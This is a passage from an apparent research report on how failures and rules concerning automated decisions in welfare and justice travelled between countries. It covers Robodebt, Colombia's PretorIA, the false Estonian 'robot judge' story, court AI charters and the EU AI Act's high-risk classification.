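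The scandal may also have shaped the AI Act, as people often suppose, but the 2022 debate cannot establish this because it came after the first draft. The Commission proposed that draft in April 2021, and it already listed decisions about public benefits as high-risk, meaning that the law would allow such AI only under added duties such as testing, records and human oversight. The scandal came early enough to influence that entry, since the Dutch government had fallen three months before the proposal, but the drafters also knew of other cases and had general reasons to worry about the use of AI in benefits decisions.

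### Robodebt: an average mistaken for a fact

Australia pays some social security benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Recipients report their own earnings. From July 2015 the government checked these reports against tax office records, which often covered a much longer period. To compare the two, the software spread the recorded income evenly over every fortnight in that period.

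Suppose someone earns 1,000 dollars in each of the first 13 fortnights of a year, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefits. The tax record shows 13,000 dollars for the year, an average of 500 dollars per fortnight.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Working, no benefit | On benefit, no work |
| Real earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $500 | $500 |

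The person truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefit, but the system now shows earnings of 500 dollars a fortnight for those months, or 6,500 dollars in total. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100 dollars a fortnight (a simplified rate), the person appears to have been overpaid 200 dollars each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, that makes a false debt of 2,600 dollars. Averaging also understates earnings in the first half of the year, but this doesn't reduce the debt, because the person claimed no benefit then.

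The error depends on how long the person worked. At the same wage, someone who worked 6 or 20 of the 26 fortnights would wrongly appear to have earned about 4,600 dollars while on benefit. The error is largest for someone who worked exactly half the year, and it is zero only when earnings are the same every fortnight. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* reports that Peter Whiteford of the Australian National University analysed official data and found that almost nobody with earnings while on benefit had completely stable earnings.

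The scheme then required recipients to explain the difference. If they didn't, it charged them a debt based on the software's assumption. Lawyers told LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, that this reversed the burden of proof. Agencies had used averaging before Robodebt, but rarely and usually with the recipient's agreement.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy of the Federal Court declared the debts invalid where officials had relied on averaged tax data alone, and approved a settlement of about A$112 million. He saw little evidence that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy.

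A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, then uncovered new material. The claimants added an allegation of misfeasance in public office, which covers officials who knowingly or recklessly exceed their powers. In June 2026, Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia approved a further A$475 million in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). He found that the government had continued the scheme despite legal advice and many tribunal decisions against averaging. He also noted many documented deaths connected with the debts.

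The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, two of which deal directly with automated decisions. One calls for a consistent legal framework under which people can seek review, agencies explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts can examine the business rules and algorithms. The other calls for a body with power to audit such systems for fairness and bias. Carney judges in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

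The recommendations wisely refer to automation instead of AI. A law that covered only learning systems would not have applied to Robodebt, which did its damage with a single division calculation. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* nevertheless treats the scheme as a warning about AI.

On the day of the 2021 judgment, the opposition politician Bill Shorten complained that no Australian minister had lost a job over Robodebt, while the whole Dutch government had resigned over what he called a similar scheme (Shorten 2021). CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* reports that the Royal Commission quoted Alston, the UN official who also had a part in the Dutch case, on the digital welfare state. The Commission's call for open algorithms matches the Hague court's reasoning, but quoting Alston doesn't show that the idea came from there. Robodebt's documented legal effects are mostly in Australia.

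### Samagra Vedika and INSS: failures that travelled less

The Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to combine residents' records from many databases, such as vehicle registrations and property records. Names and addresses are often spelled differently across these databases, so the software estimates whether two entries describe the same person. If it links a poor applicant to a car owner with a similar name, the family appears too rich for subsidised food. In one case, it wrongly identified a rickshaw puller in Hyderabad as a car owner, and his family lost its food card.

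Telangana cancelled more than 1.8 million food cards between 2014 and 2019. It is unclear how many of these cancellations the software caused, because the total includes years before the state used it. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered officials to check the cancellations in person, and they found that thousands of the affected households were entitled to food.

Brazil's national social security institute (INSS) pays pensions and sickness benefits. Facing a queue of about two million claims, it expanded its use of software that decides simpler claims by checking them against a national register of jobs and contributions. This is quick when the register is complete. Farm workers are at particular risk because much of their work was informal and never recorded there, so the software may refuse a claim when a clerk would have asked for other proof.

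Both cases harmed people who were least able to bear it, but they seem to have had much less influence abroad than SyRI. Language does not explain this well. India's Supreme Court works in English, while material on SyRI and the childcare scandal had to be translated from Dutch. Portuguese may have kept the INSS refusals out of foreign debate, although translation was possible there too.

Litigation is a better explanation. The judges in The Hague ruled on the system itself, under a convention that dozens of countries have signed, so lawyers elsewhere could quote their reasoning. India's Supreme Court dealt with the cancelled cards but gave no comparable ruling on the software. In Brazil, people sue INSS in very large numbers, but a judge who grants a pension normally decides only whether one person qualifies, so thousands of these judgments may correct individual errors without setting a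 precedent on automated refusals.

COMPAS doesn't fit this explanation, because the court allowed its use. Its reputation abroad comes largely from an analysis that ProPublica published seven weeks before the ruling. Press coverage and its timing therefore matter too. Detailed reporting on Samagra Vedika reached many readers abroad only in early 2024, weeks after EU negotiators had settled the main terms of the AI Act. Robodebt's challengers won in court and the English-language press covered the scheme for years, but it left few documented traces in foreign law. Perhaps people writing rules for AI saw a failure of simple arithmetic as irrelevant, though six cases are too few to test that idea.

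Foreign failures may even be better known than domestic ones. Sahdev objects that India's draft rules would protect people in court from black-box scores but not welfare applicants. He supports this argument with *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks's book about welfare technology in the United States, and never mentions Telangana.

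## 2018 to 2022: an Argentine tool reaches Colombia and a false report about Estonia spreads

Besides warnings about bad software, a working tool and a false report also crossed borders in these years. From late 2018, developers from Buenos Aires helped Colombia's Constitutional Court build a tool for sorting human rights cases. The tool worked, though it was more modest than the early publicity promised. In March 2019 the press began to report that Estonia was designing a "robot judge" for small claims. The reports made Estonia famous for a tool it never had, and its justice ministry denied them almost three years later.

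### Prometea in Buenos Aires

The public prosecutor's office of the city of Buenos Aires began using Prometea in September 2017. Prosecutors there must give a legal opinion on cases that reach the city's highest court. Prometea finds documents and tracks deadlines for them, but its main function is prediction. It compares a new case with earlier ones and drafts an opinion proposing the solution those cases received. A prosecutor who agrees with the draft only has to sign it.

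According to Universidad del Rosario's *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales, no sustituirlas* (2026), a 2020 Inter-American Development Bank study found that the time to prepare a set of contract documents fell from 90 minutes to one, and the time for requests to send a case to trial fell from 167 days to 38. These figures don't measure whether the documents were accurate.

### How the tool reached Bogotá

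A tutela is an urgent claim that anyone in Colombia can bring to protect a fundamental right, such as the right to health. Any judge can hear it and must decide within ten days. Every ruling then goes to the Constitutional Court, which may review it. *PretorIA and automating the processing of human rights cases* (Saavedra and Upegui, 2021) reports that the Court received 620,242 tutela cases in 2019 and issued 404 rulings on them. Each month two justices choose which cases to review, using summaries written by law students. The justices don't have to justify each choice. After allegations that a justice had taken bribes to influence the selection, the Court adopted more detailed criteria in 2015.

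Sierra Cadena (2024), in *Implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial en las Altas Cortes de Colombia*, credits chance and friendship with bringing Prometea to Colombia's Constitutional Court. Sierra Cadena, a law professor at the Universidad del Rosario in Bogotá, met Juan Corvalán at a conference in Paris. Corvalán is a Buenos Aires prosecutor who also directs the AI laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires. In September 2018 the Court's secretary general told Sierra Cadena that the selection system was close to collapse, and he suggested trying AI. Corvalán came to see the process, and in November the Court, the Universidad del Rosario and the Argentine side signed an agreement to test Prometea.

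The test lasted about three months. The laboratory reported that Prometea had analysed 2,016 rulings in two minutes and picked out the 32 most urgent. The Court was more cautious in its account and emphasised poor-quality data, the difficulty of reading legal language, possible bias and unresolved questions about who owned the code.

The Court then looked at alternatives. An alliance of companies and institutions that was considering whether to support the project invited proposals from five teams, including groups from MIT and New York University. The Buenos Aires laboratory won, partly because it already knew the Court from the pilot, and the alliance agreed to fund the work. Neither the Court nor the council that manages the judiciary's budget paid for development, and the donors had no say in the design. Learning fits best among the mechanisms that Simmons and colleagues describe, since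 the Court ran a trial and compared offers, although its personal contact with the laboratory came before the comparison.

### What Colombia left out

The Universidad del Rosario's invitation to the February 2019 presentation of the pilot implied that the Court already had a finished system. Academics and civil society groups objected that the process lacked transparency. Universidad de los Andes hosted a debate in response. Its event notes (Universidad de los Andes, 2021) describe a tool that would use machine learning to flag urgent cases, produce documents through a chat assistant and connect to a blockchain (a shared digital record that is hard to alter). According to the notes, the tool was a pilot and was not in use for all tutelas. In July 2019 several of the groups held a workshop at the Court with its staff.

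Development started that autumn, and the Court presented the result in July 2020 under a new name, PretorIA, after the praetors who administered justice in ancient Rome. PretorIA differs from Prometea in almost every way.

| | Prometea in Buenos Aires | PretorIA in Bogotá |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Cases on which a prosecutor must give an opinion | Lower-court rulings on tutelas |
| Produces | A draft opinion proposing an outcome | Labels, search results, lists of criteria and statistics |
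| Predicts an outcome | Yes | No |
| How people use it | By chat or voice | Through a web page |
| Where the data sit | On a blockchain | In the Court's own databases |

Saavedra and Upegui, who work for Dejusticia, a research centre that took part in the workshop, attribute the removal of prediction mainly to the different tasks of the two institutions. A prosecutor has to propose an outcome, so a predicted outcome is useful. The justices who select tutelas only decide which cases deserve a closer look, and other justices rule on them later. Critics had complained before the redesign, and the Court had listened to them. Their criticism may have made the Court more careful in describing the tool, since by early 2020 its president was saying publicly that the system was still in training.

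PretorIA labels each ruling with categories the Court has chosen, and a justice's staff can search for every ruling with a given combination of labels. Sierra Cadena lists 33 selection criteria. Some concern the claimant's situation, such as extreme poverty or being a minor, because a tool that looked only for violations of the right to health might miss the people most at risk.

Accounts differ on whether PretorIA uses machine learning. Sierra Cadena writes that the team trained the algorithm on 2,500 rulings, reaching 92% reliability in the pilot and 80% in the full version, where the criteria were harder. The Court's technical staff told Saavedra and Upegui in late 2020 that people write the rules, which assign a label when one expression appears in a ruling and another does not. On this account, the 2,500 rulings were used to check the software's labels against labels people had assigned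 by hand. The staff are probably right about the finished tool, because they had just reviewed its source code. If they are, PretorIA may not count as AI under the EU's AI Act. Hand-written rules are easier to inspect and correct, but people have to keep labelling new rulings to check that the rules still work.

The Court can do this work itself. Between July and October 2020 the Argentine laboratory taught the Court's new team of two computer scientists and two statisticians how the code worked. Even between two Spanish-speaking countries, the transfer consisted more of a team and its experience than of a product. No rules came with it. Colombia had no specific AI legislation, and by the end of 2020 nobody had changed the Court's procedures to regulate PretorIA.

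### PretorIA in 2026

PretorIA was still in use as of March 2026 and processed about 4,500 cases a day, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Colombia* (2026), which describes it as a trained search engine. People still review every case individually and make the selection.

Other figures on the same page are less reliable. The page lists Prometea as a second tool in current use at the Colombian court and credits it with cutting the selection of urgent cases from 96 days to two minutes, with 96% accuracy. Saavedra and Upegui describe Prometea in Colombia only as a short pilot, and the two-minute figure matches the laboratory's publicity for that pilot, so the figures are probably of little use for judging PretorIA. There seem to be no independent measurements of how much time PretorIA saves, although in 2021 Saavedra and Upegui suggested simply timing the law students' summaries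 with and without it.

In Universidad del Rosario's article, Erick Rincón, dean of its law faculty, argues that PretorIA, which the university helped build, only supports an administrative step and does not replace the judge. But the Constitutional Court has held that selecting tutelas is a judicial act, not an administrative one. The difference matters because most claimants never get past selection. If the software misses a label, staff searching by that label won't find the case, a weakness it shares with Brazil's VICTOR. A claimant can ask the Court to consider a case, and certain officials can insist on a second look, but the claimant has no right to a review and cannot appeal a refusal.

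### The robot judge

On 25 March 2019 the American magazine Wired published an article about AI in the Estonian government. According to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Estonia hoped to design and launch a "robot judge" that would decide small claims and reduce a backlog. The article focused on Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, who worked at the economics ministry, not the justice ministry.

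Three other pieces, all relying on Wired, retold the story within days. Bournemouth University's blog post *Can AI be a fair judge in court?* (29 March 2019) called the AI judge Estonia's latest ambitious project. Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* added that the system would handle claims under €7,000, that a losing party could appeal to a human judge and that the work was at an early stage. Tangermann's *Estonia is Building a "Robot Judge" to Help Clear Legal Backlog* said the justice ministry had "officially" asked for the system.

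Some versions made the project sound closer to completion. A headline in the legal publication Law360 Canada, *Estonia set to introduce 'AI judge' in small claims court*, presented a hope as an imminent plan. Harvard International Review's *Your Honor, AI* said that Estonia had "developed and piloted" the software during 2019, though nobody had piloted anything of the kind, and that a small claim there might already go differently from one anywhere else in the world.

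Researchers as well as newspapers spread the story that Estonia was the first country to introduce AI judges, according to *Algorithms, Rule of Law, and the Future of Justice* (Cantero Gamito and Gentile, 2023). The Estonian judge Kai Härmand reports in *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements* (2023) that a web search for "robot judge" returned 58.9 million results in January 2023 and 36.5 million in March. The count is unstable and includes pages unrelated to Estonia, so it shows interest in the idea more than belief in the story.

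The justice ministry responded on 16 February 2022, after many enquiries, with *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022). It called the Wired article misleading and wrote of the public sector, "There hasn't been that kind of project or even an ambition". The ministry did want to automate procedural steps, including some procedural decisions, and did not rule out AI assistance for judges in future. There was a real plan to automate simple debt cases, which could easily have been mistaken for a plan to replace judges, although how the misunderstanding arose is unclear. Härmand's article supports the denial, since the only automation she describes in Estonian small claims is a semi-automatic procedure dating from 2006.

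A policy brief by Cantero Gamito and Gentile, published nineteen months after the denial, corrects the robot judge story but still presents Estonia as a source of lessons for other court systems because of its long record with digital services. It is not known how many policy papers continued to repeat the original claim as fact.

### What Estonia runs

The procedure dating from 2006 is the order for payment, a simplified way to collect a debt. One department of one courthouse handles these orders for the whole country, and they make up about half of all civil cases. Creditors deal with the court electronically. The software tracks deadlines, generates documents and sends them without a signature. Court officials run the process and check some details by hand, such as the debtor's address. In 2022 the ministry planned to automate the procedure further, which seemed feasible because it has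 few steps.

This clerical system handles an unusually large share of the caseload and does not need AI. The ministry named only two court projects that used machine learning in 2022, one to transcribe hearings and one to remove personal details from published rulings. At a workshop in Tartu in March 2023, Supreme Court representatives praised the wider digital system for taking over repetitive work, but some lower-court judges complained of recurring glitches and found paper more efficient.

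Government agencies had gone further by 2019. Bournemouth University's post mentions algorithms that examine satellite images to determine when fields need cutting and others that match unemployed people with employers. According to IAPP's summary, such technology had replaced government workers in 13 cases.

Estonian lawyers have argued about these uses more than about robot judges. In 2018 an expert group working on the national AI strategy proposed several changes to the law. The justice ministry then drafted a bill to amend the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. The bill, which reached parliament in 2022, would have sharply limited automation where officials have discretion to weigh the circumstances of a case, and would have restricted self-learning algorithms. Härmand reported in 2023 that discussion had stalled and parliament had not adopted the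 bill.

Ivo Pilving, a Supreme Court judge, concluded in 2022 that Estonia's rules on compensation for unlawful state action were already well suited to automated decisions. EU law also limits what Estonia can do. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. In March 2023 Priit Pikamäe, the Estonian advocate general at the EU's Court of Justice, argued that "decision" in that provision has a broad meaning. The AI Act has since added further duties.

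### Influence without a practice

Officials can emulate a foreign system that does not exist, because emulation depends only on what they believe another country has done. Learning from one is harder, since Estonia's reported robot judge never heard a case and so produced no results. The Estonian story clearly influenced public debate. For example, MaltaToday's *I, Your Honour* used it to discuss whether robots could take over Malta's small claims tribunal, where lawyers decide disputes worth less than €5,000.

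There is no comparable evidence that the false report about Estonia changed a law or led a court to buy software. Law360 Canada's article mentioned Estonia alongside Canada's directive on automated government decisions, but the report cannot have prompted the directive, which Canada had already launched. The report may have encouraged some countries to rule out AI judges or others to consider them, but that is a guess.

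The reputation may even have hidden an example that was less newsworthy but more useful for other countries, the small courthouse team that handles half of Estonia's civil cases with fairly ordinary software. Estonians also looked abroad for ideas. In an article written around 2020 for the Estonian courts' yearbook, the software firm Net Group proposed tools to help judges search files and prepare routine orders. Its examples of AI in court came from the Netherlands, from China, which it considered well ahead of everyone else, and from France, where an experiment ended because the software could not handle the nuances of redundancy pay.

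## 2018 to 2022: the first written rules for AI in courts

When Estonia's justice ministry denied the robot judge story in 2022, Europe and Brazil already had written rules for AI in courts, in CEPEJ's ethical charter and Brazil's Resolution 332. That December, China's Supreme People's Court issued its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). All three leave the final decision to a person. They differ much more on who has to obey them, what a court must do about a biased tool, and whether anyone can refuse AI.

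### Who wrote the rules and who must follow them

CEPEJ adopted the Charter at a plenary meeting in Strasbourg on 3 and 4 December 2018. The chair of its working group on the quality of justice, João Arsénio de Oliveira, presented the draft, according to *Adoption of a European Ethical Charter on the use of artificial intelligence* (2018) by UIHJ, an international association of bailiffs and other judicial officers that took part in the meeting. In a note published with the Charter, CEPEJ (2018) addressed it to start-ups selling legal technology as well as to public bodies, lawmakers and legal professionals, but it is not binding on any of them.

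The CNJ's members approved Resolution 332 on 14 August 2020, and its president, Dias Toffoli, signed it a week later. The resolution binds the courts, and Article 26 provides for investigating breaches and, where appropriate, punishing those responsible. But the rules did not cover VICTOR, which belongs to the Supreme Court.

VICTOR's builders still had a say in the rules. In *Direito e Inteligência Artificial*, Peixoto (2020) lists himself as VICTOR's academic coordinator and a member of the CNJ's working group on AI ethics. A judge from Rondônia, the state where the Sinapses platform originated, opened the panels at the launch event.

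The Chinese Opinions are a judicial policy, not a law, and the Blavatnik School of Government describes them as guidance. They still carry weight inside the court system because the country's highest court issued them and set deadlines for courts to have a working system of judicial AI by 2025 and a more advanced one by 2030. *Chinese courts must implement AI system by 2025* (Cao, 2022) reported the first deadline as a requirement. Only five of the 20 articles set out principles, and most of the others list tools that courts should build or adopt. The Opinions therefore push courts to use more AI while also setting limits on its use.

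| | CEPEJ Charter (2018) | Brazil's Resolution 332 (2020) | China's Opinions (2022) | Likely origin of the Brazilian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Guidance only | Binding on all courts except the Supreme Court | Policy for all courts | The CNJ's own powers |
| Human decision | The judge can check the data behind a result and depart from it | The user can review a proposal and its data, and need not follow it | AI may never decide in the judge's place | The Charter, with close wording |
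| Transparency | Understandable methods, outside audits, certification | Stated aims, documented risks, explanations that a person can audit | Systems open to examination, with their limits explained simply | Partly the Charter |
| Bias | Tools must not reproduce or worsen discrimination | Test before use, then correct or withdraw | Tools must be free of discrimination | Principle from the Charter, procedure from Brazil |
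| Criminal cases | Particular concern about discrimination | Discouraged, with exceptions | No specific clause | Uncertain |
| Registration | No register | Report to the CNJ, deposit on Sinapses, public list | Filing with the bodies responsible | Brazil |
| Refusing AI | Recourse to a court, which CEPEJ later developed into an opt-out | Notice, but no right to refuse | Users may decline AI help or stop using it | No equivalent rule |

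### What Brazil took from the Charter

The preamble to Brazil's resolution cites the Charter, and the resolution's wording is closest to the Charter's in the articles on user control. In its note, CEPEJ says judges should be able to return at any time to the decisions and data behind a result, and should remain free to depart from it. Article 17 of the resolution protects both freedoms in similar words. CEPEJ also says people should be told "in clear and understandable language" whether an AI tool's proposed solution is binding, and Article 18 requires a notice "in clear and precise language".

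The resolution also resembles the Charter in its rules on data. The Charter calls for certified sources, protection of the data's integrity and a secure technical environment. Articles 13 to 16 of the resolution require secure sources, preferably governmental, and systems that prevent changes to the data before training and follow established security standards. Article 20 repeats the Charter's advice to use teams from several disciplines, and the CNJ added a requirement to seek diversity of gender, race and disability, among other characteristics. A court can depart from the diversity requirement only by giving reasons, such as a lack of suitable staff.

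People close to the resolution connected it to the Charter from the start. In the launch programme, CNJ (2020) named one panel "Sob o controle do usuário" ("under the user's control"), which is closer to the Charter's phrase than to the resolution's chapter heading, "user control". The speaker was Eunice Prado, a judge from Pernambuco who later wrote *Os desafios do controle ético da inteligência artificial aplicada pelo juiz*, the article that describes the Charter as the resolution's basis. *Ética e inteligência artificial no Poder Judiciário* (Souza, 2022) also interprets the resolution by comparing its provisions with the Charter's principles.

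### What Brazil added

The Charter calls on designers and courts to avoid reproducing discrimination but leaves the method to them. Article 7 of the resolution requires a court to check, before a model goes into use, whether prejudice or generalisations influenced its development. If the court finds bias, it must correct the model or, if it cannot remove the bias, stop using the model and record why.

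Other additions deal with managing dozens of projects in separate courts. Besides the duties to report projects, deposit models and avoid duplicating them, the resolution requires the CNJ to publish a list of models. Models that courts develop must have an interface that other systems can use. Courts must also report harmful incidents to the CNJ, and they need its permission to introduce facial recognition. The CNJ already ran a shared platform, which a body writing for dozens of sovereign states could hardly have imposed.

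The origin of the rule on criminal cases is harder to trace. Ferrari and colleagues say that foreign debates, such as the one over *Loomis*, the Wisconsin case about COMPAS, partly inspired the resolution. Article 23 only discourages AI in criminal matters, and it exempts software that helps calculate sentences, checks whether a defendant is a repeat offender or sorts files. Ferrari and colleagues overstate the rule when they describe the resolution as prohibiting AI in criminal sentencing and risk assessment.

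Another clause forbids tools that check for repeat offending from suggesting a conclusion worse for the defendant than the judge would have reached without them. This is difficult to enforce, because nobody can observe what the judge would have decided without the tool. In 2025 the CNJ replaced the whole resolution with *Resolução nº 615*, which has a stricter list of prohibited uses.

### China's text and its own sources

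The preamble to the Chinese Opinions cites Communist Party doctrine, the national five-year plan and the national AI development plan, but no foreign text. Some of the principles, such as national security and "Core Socialist Values", have no counterpart in the Charter. Others, including fairness, transparency and the supporting role of AI, are similar in substance but worded differently.

China's highest court adopted a ban on discrimination and a duty to be transparent without any visible European source, so Brazil might have done the same. The close matches in Articles 17 and 18 are better evidence of borrowing than the shared principles. Still, the Chinese drafters may well have read the Charter, which had been public for four years, and chosen not to cite it.

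Article 5 of the Opinions is the firmest statement on human decision-making in the three texts. However far the technology advances, AI may not decide in place of a judge, and the judge remains responsible for the result. But the same article allows AI results to be used as a reference in supervising judges, and Article 10 supports software that issues warnings about rulings. The official English version calls this "warning deviation of adjudicative criteria", while the Chinese original, the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见* (2022), refers more clearly to early warnings about how far a ruling deviates. A judge may ignore the software's suggestion, but a supervisor may then receive an alert.

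The English version could also mislead readers about registration. Article 6 requires that AI systems accept "examination, evaluation and registration", which could suggest a register like Brazil's Sinapses. The Chinese word for "registration", *bei'an*, usually means filing information for the record. Article 6 doesn't name the body that should receive the filings, and it doesn't create a public list.

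The Opinions have no special rule for criminal cases and do not exclude them. Article 8 supports AI assistance with judgments for "all causes of action". Excluding criminal trials would have been awkward, since Shanghai had been using its System 206 in them since 2019.

### Three versions of the right to refuse

The texts differ on what a person who wants no AI in their case can do. CEPEJ's note on the Charter mentions a right to legal advice and to go before a court. In December 2020, CEPEJ published a study on certifying court AI, described in detail in Radu (2026), *Best practices in promoting the use of AI applications*. Under the study, a court that uses AI in reaching a decision must promptly tell the defendant, who may opt out. The study describes what a certified system should offer, so a defendant could not rely on it as a binding rule in a national court.

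Brazil's resolution defines a user as someone with a right to control the system and counts litigants and lawyers as users. But no article gives them a right to refuse the system's use, and litigants get only the notice that Article 18 requires.

China's Opinions let every user choose whether to accept AI help and stop using it at any time, but this right concerns a person's own use of a product. It clearly allows a litigant to close a court chatbot and a judge to ignore a drafting tool. It is much less clear that a litigant could stop the judge from running a similar-case search on the file, which CEPEJ's opt-out does cover.

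### Rules written after the tools, and before them

Brazil and China regulated tools that courts were already using, and Chinese courts had been using them for seven years. *SPC Issues Policy on AI Judicial Application* (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2023) describes China's Opinions as a summary of Chinese experience, including earlier rules on online litigation and mediation. Article 30 of Brazil's resolution applies the rules to models already in development or in use. But the bias test in Article 7 takes place before a model goes into use, and the resolution doesn't explain how to test one that is already running.

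According to Radu, the Charter was meant to prevent problems before they arose. It is plausible that most European courts had no AI in 2018, as is often assumed, but this is hard to verify because CEPEJ only began mapping court tools in 2023. CEPEJ's own note described the integration of AI into court systems as already growing exponentially. The Charter could draw on the failure of COMPAS abroad, and it included a scale for judging future tools. Digital Watch's *European Ethical Charter on the use of AI in judicial systems* describes this scale as an appendix that sorts uses into four groups, from those to encourage to those that call for extreme reservation.

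CEPEJ wrote its principles before most of the tools existed, which made it harder to be specific. Its certification study, with indicators for each principle, appeared four months after the CNJ's Resolution 332. A practical assessment tool followed in December 2023, covering procurement, design and use, and including risks such as profiling judges or reusing a model trained for another purpose. The CNJ, which had projects to manage, had turned the same principles into procedures more than three years earlier.

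### Who set the standard

China's courts were among the earliest users of AI but issued a general text only after Europe and Brazil had, and the Brazilian resolution cites a European charter. This doesn't support the idea that the countries that used AI first wrote the standard for everyone else.

Brazil's rules come closer to another reading, in which European soft law supplied the words and the countries using AI supplied the examples. But the CNJ also added the bias procedure, the reporting duties and the shared platform, which did more than examples to make the principles usable. The Charter's best-known example was American. The reading doesn't fit China at all, because the Opinions contain no identifiable European wording.

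The Charter gained recognition quickly, though much of the evidence for this comes from people connected with the Council of Europe. Several delegations called it a reference document at a conference of justice ministers in Strasbourg in October 2019, according to minutes published by CEPEJ (2019). Oberto, who chairs another CEPEJ working group, says in *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Activities* (2024) that people have presented it worldwide. Later Council of Europe guidelines on generative AI require courts to respect the Charter alongside three treaties, which is unusual for a text that nobody can enforce. Brazil's citation of the Charter is the best evidence of its influence because it came from outside the organisation.

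There is much less sign that other countries cited the Brazilian or Chinese texts. The paper *Risk and danger in the introduction of algorithms to courts* compares Brazil's resolution with the Charter and calls the Brazilian rules "heavily inspired" by European ones, although it gives the resolution the wrong number. China sought foreign readers by publishing an English version of the Opinions on the day they appeared. In April 2025 a vice-president of the Supreme People's Court described China's smart courts to chief justices from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a bloc that includes Russia and India, according to the court's *Deng Xiuming addresses SCO chief justices meeting on AI application in judiciary* (2025). The speech shows that China wanted an audience, but not that any of the visiting courts adopted its rules.

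There is no sign that Colombia's Constitutional Court used Brazil's Resolution 332 when it introduced PretorIA in 2020, although the court had no AI rules of its own and was a natural candidate to borrow Brazil's. A researcher in Bogotá could easily find the text, because a register of AI policies at the city's Universidad de los Andes lists it. The register classifies it under guidelines, although the resolution binds Brazilian courts.

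## 2021 to 2026: the EU AI Act and its influence abroad

Unlike the CEPEJ charter that Brazil borrowed from, the EU's AI Act is binding. It applies to courts and agencies in every member state, and to companies elsewhere that sell to them. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to the Commission's *AI Act* page, the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". But no European court has yet had to meet its main duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, a new law postponed them to December 2027.

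### Which court and agency tools are high-risk

The Act regulates AI by use. It bans a few uses, such as predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a personality profile, and puts heavy duties on high-risk systems. Annex III of the adopted text, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), lists the high-risk uses. Most other systems face few duties or none.

In the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, the entry for justice covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to the facts of a case. The entry for public benefits covers systems that assess eligibility or that grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. In migration, the list includes lie detectors, risk assessments of travellers, and systems that help examine asylum, visa and residence applications. Risk scores for defendants come under law enforcement,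 where the European Commission gives the example of a risk-assessment tool for judges in criminal proceedings, the role COMPAS had in Wisconsin.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* page applies the entry to software that checks sickness-benefit claims for signs of fraud and passes suspicious ones to a human case handler. The software is high-risk even though the case handler decides, because a flag can lead to a benefit being delayed, suspended or refused. The Dutch tax administration's childcare model similarly influenced who came under suspicion. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about one person's claim is also high-risk, but one that only looks up facts, such as the applicant's age, may not be.

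It escapes through Article 6(3), which exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out four conditions, and meeting any one is enough:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review.
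- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

No system that profiles people can use the exemption. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it into use under its own name, decides whether one of the exemption's conditions applies. It must write down its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to the authorities on request. The 2026 amendments kept the registration requirement but dropped the short summary of the provider's grounds, so the database will show which condition a provider relied on without the reasons for its decision.

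### Two tools, step by step

The steps on the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* page start with whether the software is AI as the Act defines it and what its provider intends it to do. The next steps are whether the system is on the Annex III list and, if it is, whether the exemption applies. The Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page discusses tools that transcribe hearings and tools that read the facts of a case and propose how the law applies to them.

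| Step | Transcribing hearings | Proposing how the law applies |
|---|---|---|
| Is it AI? | Yes, speech recognition learns from data | Yes, if it learned from past cases or uses a language model |
| What is it for? | Turning audio into text, separating speakers, correcting legal terms | Analysing the facts, finding relevant law and precedents, suggesting how they apply |
| Is that use on the list? | No, because it does not interpret facts or law | Yes, because it assists with the judge's core task |
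| Does the exemption apply? | It doesn't need one | No, because it influences the decision |
| Result | No high-risk duties | All high-risk duties |

The transcription tool is not classed as high-risk, even though its errors may enter the evidence and affect someone's rights. The Commission accepts this because the classification depends on the system's purpose, not on the harm a mistake could do. This is lenient, since an appeal court that works from the transcript may never hear the recording. Adding a function that finds where a topic came up in the hearing would not change the classification, but adding one that picks out the key arguments could make the system high-risk.

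The other tool counts as a search engine if it finds rulings by keyword or area of law. If it reads the facts and chooses the precedents, it helps to apply the law, and a judge's final say doesn't exempt it. A provider can't gain an exemption by dividing a product into harmless modules, because the Commission assesses them together if their joint output may influence the outcome.

These examples come from draft guidelines, so details may change. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026. The Commission issued a draft on 19 May, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and took comments until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page.

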